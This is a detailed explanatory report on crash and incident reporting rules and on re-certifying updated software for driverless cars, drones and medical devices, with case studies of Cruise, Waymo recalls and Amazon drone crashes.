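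Under NHTSA's order, the five-day deadline applies if a crash kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag or involves a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For driverless systems, it also applies if a vehicle needs towing. The five days start when the company hears of the crash, even from an unverified news story or lawsuit. A company that later learns something materially new must update a five-day report by the 15th of the following month. It can ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the car was inside its ODD, and the written narrative.

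Companies previously had a shorter deadline of one day to report the most serious crashes and had to send an update on the tenth day, according to the law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. NHTSA's current reporting requirements took effect on 16 June 2025 and run until April 2028. The maximum penalty is about $836,000 for a single report that is 30 days late and about $139 million for a related series of violations.

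Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* reports that the UN rules require makers to tell the authorities about events classed as critical or significant occurrences. The United Kingdom has objected that the definition of "critical occurrence" is logically inconsistent, and that the thresholds for single events don't fit well with the categories for systemic problems. Two authorities could therefore classify the same event differently.

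One of the thresholds uses Delta-V, the change in a vehicle's speed during an impact. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the Commission wants such thresholds for every type of vehicle the regulation covers. Delta-V is a reasonable measure of how violent a crash was for the people inside the vehicle, but it is almost useless for judging harm to a pedestrian, because a two-tonne car that hits a 30-kilogram child at 6 miles per hour slows by only about 0.1 miles per hour. A reporting scheme therefore needs a separate trigger for people outside the vehicle, as NHTSA's scheme does.

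The Commission also wants makers to report leading indicators, such as near misses and risky driving, alongside lagging ones such as injuries. It tested two candidate indicators on recordings of human drivers that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. In separating crashes from normal driving, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 and the time left before a collision scored 0.832, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. These results are promising for collisions between human drivers, but driverless cars may fail in ways these measures could miss, such as driving past an officer signaling them to stop when the road ahead is empty.

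#### The European AI Act

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, but not near misses, to the national authority in the country where they occur. The deadline in the table is a maximum, and a provider must report sooner once it establishes that its system probably caused the harm.

The reporting duty applies to few systems so far, because it covers only high-risk ones and an amending law has postponed the duties for those. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in The National Law Review, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists itself, such as running critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws.

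Article 73 of the EU AI Act won't cover driverless cars or aircraft. The Act leaves them to vehicle approval and aviation law, so a robotaxi crash in Europe will fall under the vehicle rules. For medical devices, the Act as adopted in 2024 requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights, because makers already have to report injuries under medical device law.

#### Confidential reports in aviation

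US airlines have to notify accident investigators immediately of accidents and certain serious incidents. NASA runs a separate reporting system for everything else. A pilot who descends too early because of a confusing chart can write to NASA, which removes the names before anyone else reads the account. If she reports within ten days, and the mistake was neither deliberate nor criminal and didn't cause an accident, the Federal Aviation Administration will normally waive the penalty.

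NASA can promise this because it has no power to punish pilots. The promise covers the person who made the mistake, but doesn't give the airline a right to keep a crash secret.

### What Cruise left out

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the impact as a side collision, and the car began to pull over, dragging the woman about 20 feet underneath it at up to about 7 miles per hour.

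Cruise met officials from California's DMV the next day. According to the DMV's suspension order, the company didn't mention the dragging and showed a video that ended when the car first stopped. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency, asked for the rest of the video and received it on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because the company had misrepresented the safety of its technology.

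Cruise disputed this, saying it had shown the whole video. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, concluded in January 2024 that staff had tried to play the full recording for regulators but had internet problems. Staff also chose not to mention the dragging aloud, hoping the video would make it clear. More than 100 Cruise employees already knew what had happened when staff showed regulators the video.

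Cruise's first two written crash reports to NHTSA omitted the dragging of the pedestrian. The agency's one-day deadline doesn't explain the omission, because many people at the company already knew about the dragging, and the ten-day report also left it out.

Cruise paid three penalties:

- $112,500 to the California Public Utilities Commission in 2024
- $1.5 million to NHTSA under a consent order of September 2024, which also required a plan to improve its reporting
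- a criminal fine of $500,000 in November 2024, when it admitted to the Justice Department that it had provided a false record to influence a federal investigation

Losing permission to operate did Cruise far more harm. The company stopped driverless service nationwide within days of the suspension. Its chief executive resigned in November 2023, and the company dismissed nine senior staff and about a quarter of its workforce the next month. General Motors, its owner, ended funding for the robotaxi business in December 2024. General Motors had other reasons to do so, including competition and the cost of the business, so the reporting failure doesn't fully explain the decision.

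The case bears on a decision NHTSA made in 2026, when it rejected some commenters' request for independent checks of crash reports because checking would delay the reports while the evidence was fresh. The agency also pointed out that it can investigate, and that it compares reports with police records and news stories. Those are reasonable points, but a police record may not describe what a car did after its first stop. NHTSA could require companies to attach the unedited recording from 30 seconds before the impact until the car's final stop. This should cause little delay, because nobody would have to verify anything first.

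### A child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to Waymo, the car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before contact. Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) describes the injuries as minor. NHTSA and the NTSB both opened investigations.

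A company must report hitting a pedestrian within five days of learning about it, however slight the injury. Waymo learned of the collision the day it happened, so its report was due on 28 January.

Waymo argued that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 miles per hour. Impact energy grows with the square of speed, so a car at 6 miles per hour has less than a fifth of the energy it would have at 14. If the model is right, the car's quick reaction probably spared the child a much worse injury.

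But the comparison assumes that the human driver would have been going as fast as the car before braking. When a car brakes at a constant rate over a fixed distance, the square of its speed falls by a fixed amount. Here that amount is 17² − 6², or 253, so the same braking would have completely stopped a car approaching at √253, or about 15.9 miles per hour. This calculation ignores the child's movement, but it suggests that going about one mile per hour slower could have prevented the collision. A careful driver might have been going slower past a school at drop-off time, with double-parked cars hiding the pavement. It is more useful to ask whether the car was cautious enough for such a place, as NHTSA's investigators did, than to ask how fast it braked.

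A good report on this collision would give the speed limit, the car's speed over the last ten seconds or so, and the times at which the child first became visible to the sensors, the software recognised a person and the brakes began to act. It would also record whether the software had treated the school and the parked cars as reasons to slow down. The company could add its comparison with a human driver, but separately from the recorded facts and with the model's assumptions, so that someone else could rerun the model with a lower starting speed.

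NHTSA's form covers some of this, such as the car's movement before the crash and the severity of the injury. A company would have to put much of the rest in the narrative, which is one of the three items it can ask to keep confidential. The agency can demand more information once it investigates, as it did here.

### An officer hidden from view

The other hard case began on 8 May 2026, at an intersection where police officers were directing traffic by hand. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), which summarises Waymo's recall filing, reports that a Waymo car stopped when an officer signalled. Crossing traffic then briefly blocked the car's view of the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

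The crash report was due on 13 May if the crash sent anyone to hospital, set off an airbag or left a vehicle needing a tow. Otherwise it was due on 15 June, provided the damage was likely to exceed $1,000 or the Waymo car had struck the other vehicle.

The deadline for the recall report is harder to work out, because the five working days run from when the maker decides that a safety defect exists. Waymo filed recall 26E087 on 19 November, 195 days after the collision. If it met the deadline, it made that decision no earlier than 12 November. Yet AutoSpies reports that Waymo began sending out new software for the problem in mid-September and had finished by 6 November. Perhaps Waymo regarded the update as an improvement until NHTSA persuaded it that a safety defect existed. AutoSpies attributes part of the delay to talks between Waymo and NHTSA about how robotaxis should handle manual traffic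 control.

Waymo acted much faster on another problem that spring. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports that a car entered a flooded road on 20 April. Waymo restricted its fleet the same day and began the recall on 24 April. Floods are easier to avoid because a company can follow the weather forecast and mark low-lying roads on its maps, while an officer may start directing traffic anywhere. This difference could explain why the remedy for the traffic-direction problem took longer, but not why the public recall report came after that remedy was complete.

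If NHTSA knew about the defect during those talks, the delay may have done little harm to enforcement, but it did more to keep others from learning about the defect. Other companies had no public explanation that would prompt them to check whether their own software also stopped accounting for an officer its sensors could no longer detect, and police officers had no warning that a stopped car might start moving again. A firmer rule would start the reporting period when a company decides to change its software because of a crash, since that date is easier to establish than the date when somebody concluded that a defect existed.

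A good report would describe the officer's signal, how long the car obeyed it, why the software treated it as over, and whether the car asked for remote assistance. Most usefully, Waymo could search the rest of the fleet's logs for other times when a car lost sight of an officer and moved off without hitting anything, and compare them with times when a car waited. That would show whether the collision was a rare event or the first visible result of a common failure. The report should also have explained what protected people between May and September, while the old software was in use.

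### Why counts mislead

NHTSA expects 5,425 crash reports a year on automated driving systems and 3,704 on driver assistance, which needs a human driver at all times. The higher count doesn't show that automated driving systems crash more often, because companies have to report minor property damage for those systems but not for driver assistance, and vehicles in the two groups drive very different distances.

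Crash counts are hard to compare without mileage, even between companies that follow the same reporting rules. If one company reports 40 crashes in a year over 20 million miles and another reports 10 over 2 million, the first has two crashes per million miles and the second has five. In 2026, NHTSA declined to collect mileage, explaining that the order isn't a programme for "apples-to-apples" comparisons and that it can request mileage during an investigation. Reports without mileage may be enough for early warning, because a single report can reveal a defect, but nobody can use them to test a claimed crash rate.

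On its crash data page, NHTSA warns that two companies may report the same crash, and that it can't always match the reports. The threshold for minor damage took effect in June 2025, so a drop in reports since then could reflect the new threshold instead of safer driving.

An increase in reports can be just as misleading. Suppose a company had 100 reportable incidents last year and detected 30 of them. It then installs better sensors and trains its staff to report, and this year it has 80 incidents and detects 72. Its reports have more than doubled while its incidents have fallen by a fifth. Similarly, NHTSA notes that before its reporting order began in 2021, timely crash notifications were limited and inconsistent between makers. The number of known crashes was therefore bound to rise once reporting became compulsory.

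When a company reports more incidents, an assessor can often tell whether its detection has improved or its driving has worsened by looking at severity. Few companies miss a crash that puts someone in hospital, so if reports of small scrapes double while serious injuries per mile stay flat, better detection is the likelier explanation. The assessor can also search a random sample of the company's driving logs for incidents and check how many of them the company reported. This check is most important for a company that reports nothing for a year, because the lack of reports could mean safe driving or a broken reporting system.

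### Confidential or public?

The best argument for confidentiality is an accident that a shared report might have prevented. In autumn 1974, a United Airlines crew misunderstood their clearance to approach Dulles airport near Washington and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no national system for warning other airlines. About six weeks later, a TWA crew on the same approach made the same mistake and flew into the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. NASA's reporting system began in 1976.

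Pilots have sent the system well over a million reports, including accounts of their own mistakes that no instrument would have recorded. They would very likely have been less candid with the agency that can take away their licences. Because the reports are voluntary and mostly unverified, they can't show how often a problem occurs. One accident also can't prove that the system has saved lives, and aviation became safer for many other reasons.

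Publicity can make companies less candid too. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with correcting news stories that blamed their car for the first impact, when they should have been telling regulators about the second. In 2025, Tesla asked NHTSA to keep its crash narratives confidential, so the public could see that its robotaxis had crashed but not how the crashes happened.

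Most of what outsiders know about the safety of driverless cars depends on public reports. Teoh and colleagues could check Waymo's claims because they could read the crash narratives. If NHTSA had withheld the narratives, the public would have had only the company's figures and whatever the agency chose to release. Disclosure also helps people who never agreed to the risk, such as road workers and cyclists, object before the next permission is granted.

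The case for secrecy is weaker for a company than for a pilot. A pilot may be the only person who knows that she misread a chart, so nobody else may learn of the mistake if she is afraid to report it. A driverless car records its mistakes, so the company knows about them whether or not it reports them, and a regulator can order it to hand over the logs. Rivals that learn from a published crash narrative will hit fewer people, so the usual commercial objection, that rivals could learn from it, is partly a reason to publish it.

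The comparison with pilots is more apt for people who work inside the company. An engineer who thinks a crash report is incomplete, or a remote assistant who gave a car bad advice at the end of a twelve-hour shift, has much to lose by speaking up. A body without enforcement powers could take their reports in confidence, as NASA does for pilots, while crash and mileage data stayed public. More than 100 people at Cruise knew that one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian, and one of them might have reported it through such a confidential channel.

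NHTSA plans to turn its order into a permanent regulation, and the public will be able to comment on any proposal. The most valuable additions would be mileage and reports of violations near school buses and police officers. Companies already log both, and the regulator would learn of the violations before anyone was hurt.

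## Software that changes after certification

When an incident report reveals a fault, the maker usually changes the software, so the machine in service differs from the one the authority assessed. Makers also change their machines to cut costs, add features or let them work in new places. The kind of change determines how much of the evidence from the original assessment still applies.

| Kind of change | Example for the pallet truck | What the maker has to show again |
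|---|---|---|
| Bug fix | Engineers correct code that ignored a scanner fault for half a second | The truck stops after that fault, and everything else that uses the scanner's signal still works |
| Retrained model | The network that finds people trains on pictures of the new winter jackets | The network still finds everybody, in old clothes as well as new |
| New hardware | A camera with a wider view replaces the old one | Detection at every distance, and the speed of the computer that handles the larger pictures |
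| Wider ODD | The truck starts working on the loading dock | The list of hazards, the grip of the floor, the blind corners and the places where it may stop |
| Learning during service | Each truck adjusts its own model after every shift | Everything that depends on the model, after every shift |

A single update can combine several of these. Replacing one general-purpose AI model with another changes far more than ordinary retraining does, even if the truck looks the same.

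The maker can also narrow the ODD, for example by keeping the truck off the dock in the rain. This change needs the least new evidence because the truck does nothing new. Someone still has to check what happens if rain starts while the truck is on the dock.

### Tracing the effects of a change

Change-impact analysis means working out which safety claims and evidence a change puts in doubt. In conventional software, engineers can start from the code. If they change the function that times a truck's horn, they can list the other functions that use its result and retest them. They may miss an indirect effect, such as the change slowing the computer, but a reviewer can check the list.

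Nobody can draw up such a list for a trained model. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the average error over all the training pictures. No group of weights handles only crouching people, so adding a thousand pictures of winter jackets can change how the network responds to someone crouching in a T-shirt. Even two networks trained on the same pictures can make different mistakes if training starts from different random numbers.

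Suppose the old network misses the person in 10 of 10,000 test pictures and the retrained one misses the person in only 6. The new network may have corrected eight of the old mistakes and made four new ones. If all four show somebody kneeling beside a rack, the truck has a new hazard even though the network's score improved. Engineers can find such new mistakes by comparing the two networks' results picture by picture, but only for situations in the test set.

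A change can also affect safety when the network's answers stay the same. If the new network is larger and takes a tenth of a second longer to respond, a truck moving at 1.5 metres per second travels another 15 centimetres before it brakes. Its stopping distance rises from 1.35 to 1.5 metres, which uses up a third of the 45-centimetre margin in its safety case. The safety case helps here because it lists the claims that depend on the stopping distance.

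*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of research on robots and other machines with learned control, takes the strict position that nobody can presume evidence for one configuration still holds after a material change. A maker can still argue that the evidence holds, but first has to decide whether the change is material, which is the hard part for a retrained model.

### What one release can prove

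Suppose a driverless fleet covers 5 million miles a week, somewhat more than Waymo's did in the first half of 2026, and gets a new release every six weeks. Each release then drives 30 million miles. If nobody dies in those miles, the upper bound on the release's death rate under the 3/n rule is 10 per 100 million miles, about nine times the human rate of 1.09. Bringing the bound down to the human rate would take 275 million miles without a death. The fleet needs 55 weeks to drive that far, and by then it is on its tenth release.

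The company can learn more from less severe crashes. Driving 14 million miles without a serious injury or death would show that the fleet matches human drivers, and the fleet covers that distance in under three weeks. Showing that a release is no worse than the one before is harder. At Waymo's present rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, a release would have about 20 in its six weeks. Suppose an engineer raises the alarm at 29. About 3% of releases that are no worse than the last would set off a false alarm, and she would still miss about 40% of releases that raised the rate by half, to about 30 crashes.

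Companies therefore have to add up miles from several releases, and this depends on four premises:

- The company knows everything that changed, including maps, sensors and training data.
- Its comparison of the two releases would reveal any difference large enough to matter.
- The new release drives in similar places, at similar times and in similar weather.
- Small losses of safety don't accumulate from one release to the next.

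Good records can establish what changed and where the cars drive. Comparing releases is the weakest part of the argument about deaths, because a fault that causes one death in 50 million miles may not appear in any test. Small declines in safety that accumulate over many releases are easier to overlook. If each release is 5% worse than the last, no six-week comparison of crashes will reliably detect the difference, yet the tenth release is 55% worse than the first. The company can guard against this by comparing every candidate with a fixed early release as well as the current one.

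An assessor who only partly trusts the old miles can discount them, for example by counting a mile on the previous release as 0.8 of a mile on the current one, a mile on the release before that as 0.64, and so on. Over a long series of releases, the total approaches 30/(1 − 0.8), or 150 million miles, and if nobody has died the bound is 2 deaths per 100 million miles. With a factor of 0.5, the total is only 60 million miles and the bound is 5. She would need a factor of about 0.89 to reach 275 million miles.

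The assessor sets the factor by her own judgement, so the calculation shows how much trust the claim requires, but not whether that trust is justified. Discounting also works badly in the most dangerous case, when a release introduces a single deadly fault. The old miles then provide no evidence about that fault, and the assessor cannot tell from the mileage that the release introduced one.

### From a candidate to the whole fleet

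A regression is something that used to work and no longer does. Engineers look for regressions by running a candidate release through situations that earlier releases handled, using recordings, simulation and a test track. Recordings are cheap and realistic, but the other road users in them can't respond to the candidate. If it brakes earlier than the old release did, the recorded driver behind doesn't react. Tests also become less useful with repeated use. After engineers have adjusted fifty releases until each passed the same 10,000 scenes, a pass is weak evidence that the software can handle other scenes, so they need to reserve some scenes that they don't use during development.

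Next, the company can run the candidate on cars in service while the old release drives. The candidate computes what it would have done. If their choices differ once per 1,000 miles, a million miles yields 1,000 cases for engineers to review. This is a good way to find people whom the candidate fails to detect. It can't show how traffic would have reacted to the candidate's choices, because the car always follows the old release.

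The candidate then takes control of a small part of the fleet. If 5% of the cars in the example run it for a week, they cover 250,000 miles. At Waymo's injury rate, the most likely result is no injury crash, even if the candidate is twice as dangerous as its predecessor. Common events provide more evidence. If the cars normally brake hard once per 10,000 miles, the company expects about 25 such events, and 50 would stand out. A partial release can therefore catch gross faults early and limit how many people they endanger, but it provides little evidence about rare faults.

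If something goes wrong after an update, the company can roll back, which means reinstalling the previous release. Rollback is faster than writing a fix, and the company already has evidence about the old software. But the old release has to work with the current maps and hardware, and reinstalling it brings back every fault that the new one corrected. The company should test the rollback in advance and, as with any other stage of deployment, decide beforehand what result would trigger it.

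### What the law requires before an update

#### Medical devices

In the United States, a medical device manufacturer normally needs to file a new submission with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. For software that retrains often, this could mean a submission for every version. In December 2022, Congress wrote an alternative into law, the predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The manufacturer submits the plan with the device, and if the FDA authorises it, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new submission.

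The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the changes, the methods for making and testing them, and their likely impact. The edition that it replaced, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), names and defines these parts:

- The Description of Modifications lists the specific changes that the maker intends to make.
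- The Modification Protocol sets out how the maker will develop, test and introduce each change, with acceptance criteria that it fixes in advance.
- The Impact Assessment covers the benefits and risks of the changes and the maker's plan for reducing the risks.

The FDA's 2019 discussion paper that introduced the idea uses patient-monitoring software as an example. The software tracks the heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen of intensive care patients, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The maker plans to retrain it to give fewer false alarms without missing more real emergencies, and can release the retrained version if it passes the agreed tests. If the maker then finds that the software can also warn staff 15 minutes before a patient becomes unstable, the maker has to go back to the FDA before selling the software for that purpose, because prediction is a new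 use that the plan doesn't cover.

The 2024 edition covers models that people update and models that update themselves. Under this edition, test data should be independent of the training data and generally come from different sites. Many American devices reach the market because they are substantially equivalent to an older one. If the older device has a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), the new device has to match the version from before any changes under the plan, which guards against small losses accumulating from one device to the next.

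The same approach could work for the pallet truck's network. A plan could allow retraining for new work clothes, provided that the new network detects 99.9% of people in each type of clothing and detects crouching people at least as well as the old one. Using the truck at the loading dock would need a new decision. A plan is much harder to write for a model that does all of a taxi's driving. The maker of a medical scanner can test a new version on thousands of images with known diagnoses, but no set of recorded scenes can show how often a car will crash. The FDA says most of the submissions it has reviewed with such plans were for devices that use machine learning, but those devices mostly inform a clinician, who can reject their output.

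#### Vehicles

UN Regulation No. 156, in force since 2021, requires a vehicle maker to have an approved system for managing software updates. Before each update, the maker must identify the vehicles that will receive it, check that the update works with their hardware and other software, and determine whether it affects anything covered by a type approval. If it does, the maker must contact the approval authority before releasing the update. If an installation fails, the vehicle must restore the previous version or enter a safe state. These rules cover the update process, so a maker could follow them all and still install a badly trained model.

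Regulation No. 185 also requires the driving system itself to be safe. Under the usual procedure in UN regulations, the maker notifies the authority when it modifies an approved type, and the authority decides whether the approval still covers it, needs an extension or has to be replaced. This procedure suits a headlamp that changes every few years better than a driving model that changes every six weeks. The authority may delay releases if the maker reports every one, but if the maker reports only the changes it considers important, the outcome depends on its own change-impact analysis. The Dutch proposal to audit a carmaker's AI management instead of approving each model update would leave the maker to assess individual updates.

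American federal law has no equivalent step for driverless cars, so a company can send a new release to its whole fleet without federal approval.

#### The EU AI Act

The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification". A change is substantial if the provider didn't plan for it in the original assessment and it affects the system's compliance, or if it alters the system's intended purpose. For a system that keeps learning after its sale, changes that the provider predetermined and documented don't count as substantial.

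Like the FDA, the AI Act exempts planned changes, but the two differ in who approves the plan. The FDA reviews every PCCP. For many high-risk systems under the Act, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, so it decides whether its own plan is good enough. A vague plan such as "monthly retraining to improve performance" could then exempt almost any change. However, the Act requires a detailed description of the changes and of the means for keeping the system compliant, so an authority would have grounds to reject such a plan later.

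#### Aircraft and learning during service

European aviation rules classify a design change as minor if it has no appreciable effect on airworthiness, and as major otherwise. An approved design organisation can approve minor changes itself within the limits of its approval, while major ones generally go to the authority. This process assumes that the design stays fixed between approved changes, but a model that learns in flight would alter the aircraft's design without anyone having classified the change. EASA's concept paper excludes such models. Developers can still use an airline's experience to improve a model, but they have to release the improvement as a new, tested version.

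Aviation's position is the right one for any learned function that prevents injuries. If a fleet of 4,000 cars drives 5 million miles a week, each car averages 7,500 miles in six weeks. If every car learns separately, each is a separate release, and 7,500 miles without an injury crash show only that its injury crash rate is below 400 per million miles, about a hundred times the human rate. Cars avoid this problem if they pool what they learn and all receive the same tested model. Learning on the individual machine is easier to accept for functions that can't hurt anyone, such as predicting which pallet a customer will want next.

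### The school bus remedy

A change to one part of a system can turn a previously harmless feature into a hazard, as happened with Waymo's August 2025 software release. Waymo's cars already tried to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. According to the *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, this caused no trouble at school buses until the release changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After the change, the software could treat a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car could drive on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.

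| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Date of the release that contains the fault |
| Mid-September | Waymo puts the release into most of the fleet |
| 22 September | First known violation that this fault caused |
| October | Engineers find the cause; NHTSA opens an investigation on the 17th |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides to send out a fix without waiting for the next regular release |
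| 5–17 November | The fix reaches the fleet in steps |
| 2 December | The Safety Board decides on a recall of 3,067 vehicles |
| 9 November 2026 | NHTSA announces an inquiry into whether the remedy worked |

Waymo hasn't published how it tested the August release. The release would have passed a test that ended once the car had stopped for the bus, because the fault appeared only afterwards. Running the release in the background while the old software drove might have exposed the fault, since the old software would have waited when the new release would have planned to go. But the release was dated 20 August, so it was probably developed during the school holidays, when cars meet few school buses.

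A partial release wouldn't have helped much either. Waymo's fleet drove about two million miles a week at the time, according to NHTSA's *PE25013 Open Resume* (2025), which opened the investigation. Waymo attributes 12 police citations to the fault over roughly 16 million miles, or one per 1.3 million miles. At that rate, a trial of 250,000 miles, about an eighth of a week's driving, would have had more than an 80% chance of producing no citations. The cars must have broken the law more often than the police noticed, so a company that searched its own logs for violations would have had a better chance of finding the fault.

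Rolling back would have removed this fault, because earlier releases didn't have it. Waymo instead began rolling out a fix 44 days after the first violation. It may have had a good reason to keep the August release, such as other safety improvements in it, but the recall report doesn't mention whether Waymo considered rolling back.

#### Violations after the fix

The Austin school district counted five violations in November after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving* (2025). Some of them may have involved cars that were still waiting for the fix, because the rollout lasted until 17 November. But the rollout was over by 1 December, when a car passed a bus that had been standing with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute.

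CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports that this was Austin's twentieth citation of the school year. Waymo attributed only 12 citations to the August fault, so at least eight of the twenty must have had other causes or causes that Waymo hadn't identified. The fix may have fully corrected the August fault and still left much of the hazard in place.

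A violation on 12 January 2026 had a different immediate cause, the remote assistant's mistake described earlier. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car stopped for the bus and sent an assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No". The investigators haven't yet determined the probable cause. Testing only the driving software would have missed this problem, because a person made the mistake.

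Most of the violations NHTSA is reviewing happened after Waymo finished installing the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The remedy may still have lowered the rate of violations, because the period after installation was much longer and the fleet was growing. To find out, investigators need to know how many stopped school buses the cars encountered before and after installation.

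Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. Austin alone issued 20 in about fifteen weeks of autumn 2025. At that rate, it would have issued about 27 more in the roughly twenty school weeks between March and the inquiry. The absence of any is good evidence of improvement, provided the district still reviews its cameras and issues citations as before. It is weaker evidence that the November remedy worked, because Waymo has changed its software many times since.

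The recall changed nothing on the cars, because Waymo had finished the update more than three weeks before it filed the report. According to Ecoloauto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, Waymo favours further discussion of how recall procedures should apply to software that makers can update over time. There is a case for less paperwork when a company owns every car and has already updated them all. But the recall put a description of the fault, the fix and the completion date on public record, and NHTSA is now using that date to judge whether the fix worked. Without that record, nobody outside the company could tell which of a series of unannounced updates was supposed to solve the problem.

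### A restriction sent out the same day

Waymo limited its cars' exposure to floods before it had a final remedy. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), one of its empty cars entered a flooded road with a 40 mph speed limit in San Antonio on 20 April 2026, and a creek swept it away. On higher-speed roads, the software could slow down for standing water and then drive into it. Waymo tightened the weather limits on where the cars could operate and updated their maps. NHTSA (2026) confirms in a letter to the company that every affected car had this interim update by the end of the day, while the final remedy was still in development.

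Waymo could act within hours because it narrowed the operational design domain (ODD) and left the driving model unchanged. The change cast doubt on few earlier claims, and if the company restricted driving more than necessary, the main consequence was lost rides.

The restriction was still incomplete, since forecasts miss sudden storms and a low spot can flood for the first time. CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026) reports that another car got stuck in Atlanta in May after a downpour. The article describes the nationwide recall as a response to the Atlanta incident, but NHTSA's records link it to the one in San Antonio.

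Waymo might also have acted earlier. On 4 April, a crew had to pull another of its empty cars out of high water in San Antonio, according to WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026). If that car failed for the same reason, restricting service then could have prevented the loss sixteen days later. After even one such incident, a company can restrict service during heavy rain at little cost while engineers find out whether it was just bad luck.

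Waymo did not carry passengers in San Antonio again until September. By then it had updated the software to detect floodwater better and respond faster to changes in the weather, and the cars had driven themselves around the city without passengers for a few weeks. The restriction gave engineers five months to work on the repair while putting few people at risk, though the delay cost the company money.

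### Amazon's delivery drones

On 16 December 2024, two Amazon MK30 delivery drones crashed within four minutes of each other at the company's test range in Pendleton, Oregon. Each was coming in to land when its propellers stopped, one at 217 feet and the other at 183. Nobody was hurt. The NTSB's record of one of the crashes, *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, gives the probable cause as an improper altitude indication from a recent software update, which led to a loss of engine power in flight.

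Reporters disagree about the role of rain. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation, says the drones were flying in light rain. It cites NTSB documents saying that the update had made the lidar, which measures height above the ground, more prone to error in rain. But FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* reports that the NTSB's final report recorded no rain in the area that day. The probable cause doesn't mention rain either. The case is still useful because the accounts agree that the drones had a wrong altitude after an update.

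An earlier hardware change may have made the update more dangerous. Bloomberg's sources say that the previous model, the MK27, had two metal switches underneath that closed when it touched the ground. Amazon left these off the MK30. The MK27's software registered a landing only if two of its three sensors detected one, so a faulty lidar alone couldn't stop the propellers.

Suppose each sensor wrongly indicates a landing once in 10,000 flights, independently of the others. Two out of three would then agree on the mistake only about three times in 100 million flights, far less often than a single sensor would make it. An engineer assessing the lidar update would therefore have found a much larger risk in the new design than in the old one. Amazon calls Bloomberg's interpretation misleading and says that it had found ways to replicate the removed sensors and that the MK30 is the safer drone.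 The investigators named only the update as the cause, so the switches' role remains uncertain.

The crashes happened during a test of new software at a closed range, which is where such faults should appear. Testers need plenty of empty space even for a modest update. CHIRP, a British confidential reporting programme, reproduces an official account of a drone that lost control during a flight to validate an update and hit two parked aircraft. The update added visual tracking, but the drone failed because the software commanded more thrust than level flight needed.

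Amazon paused its drone flights in January 2025. The FAA approved Amazon's updates, including changes to how the drones sense altitude, on 12 March, almost three months after the crashes. A delay like this is easy to justify for a delivery drone, because a van can bring the parcel in the meantime.

### Changing too fast and fixing too late

The delay is harder to justify when a dangerous machine keeps running in the meantime. Suppose a known fault causes two dangerous events a week. A fix is ready, but there is a 5% chance that it contains a new fault that would cause 100 such events before anyone noticed, so releasing it now would cause an expected 5 events. If each week of testing halves that chance, the first week prevents 2.5 expected events while the known fault causes 2, so waiting is slightly better. A second week would prevent only 1.25 while the known fault caused another 2, so the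 company should release the fix after one week.

These figures are invented, and a company can only guess at the chance that a fix contains a new fault. The calculation still shows why a rule such as "always test for a month" or "an authority must approve each fix" will be wrong for many fixes. Waymo received 12 citations in 50 days for the August fault, each for a car that drove past a bus where a child might have been crossing. At that rate, a 30-day review would have meant about seven more citations.

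Restricting where or when a system operates changes the calculation, because it can bring the harm from each week of waiting close to zero. On 20 November 2025, the Austin school district asked Waymo to stop operating in the district during the hours when buses pick up and drop off pupils, until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it would comply. Waymo refused the district's request.

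Waymo's best argument is that its passengers would otherwise have travelled with human drivers, who also pass school buses. Five human drivers passed the same bus as the Waymo car on 12 January. The company says its updated cars perform better than people, which may be true, but it hasn't published a rate that would let anyone check. The district's request also covered only pick-up and drop-off hours within its boundaries, so the cars could have complied without recognising any buses. A similar restriction in October, when engineers had found the cause but had no fix, would have been even easier to defend.

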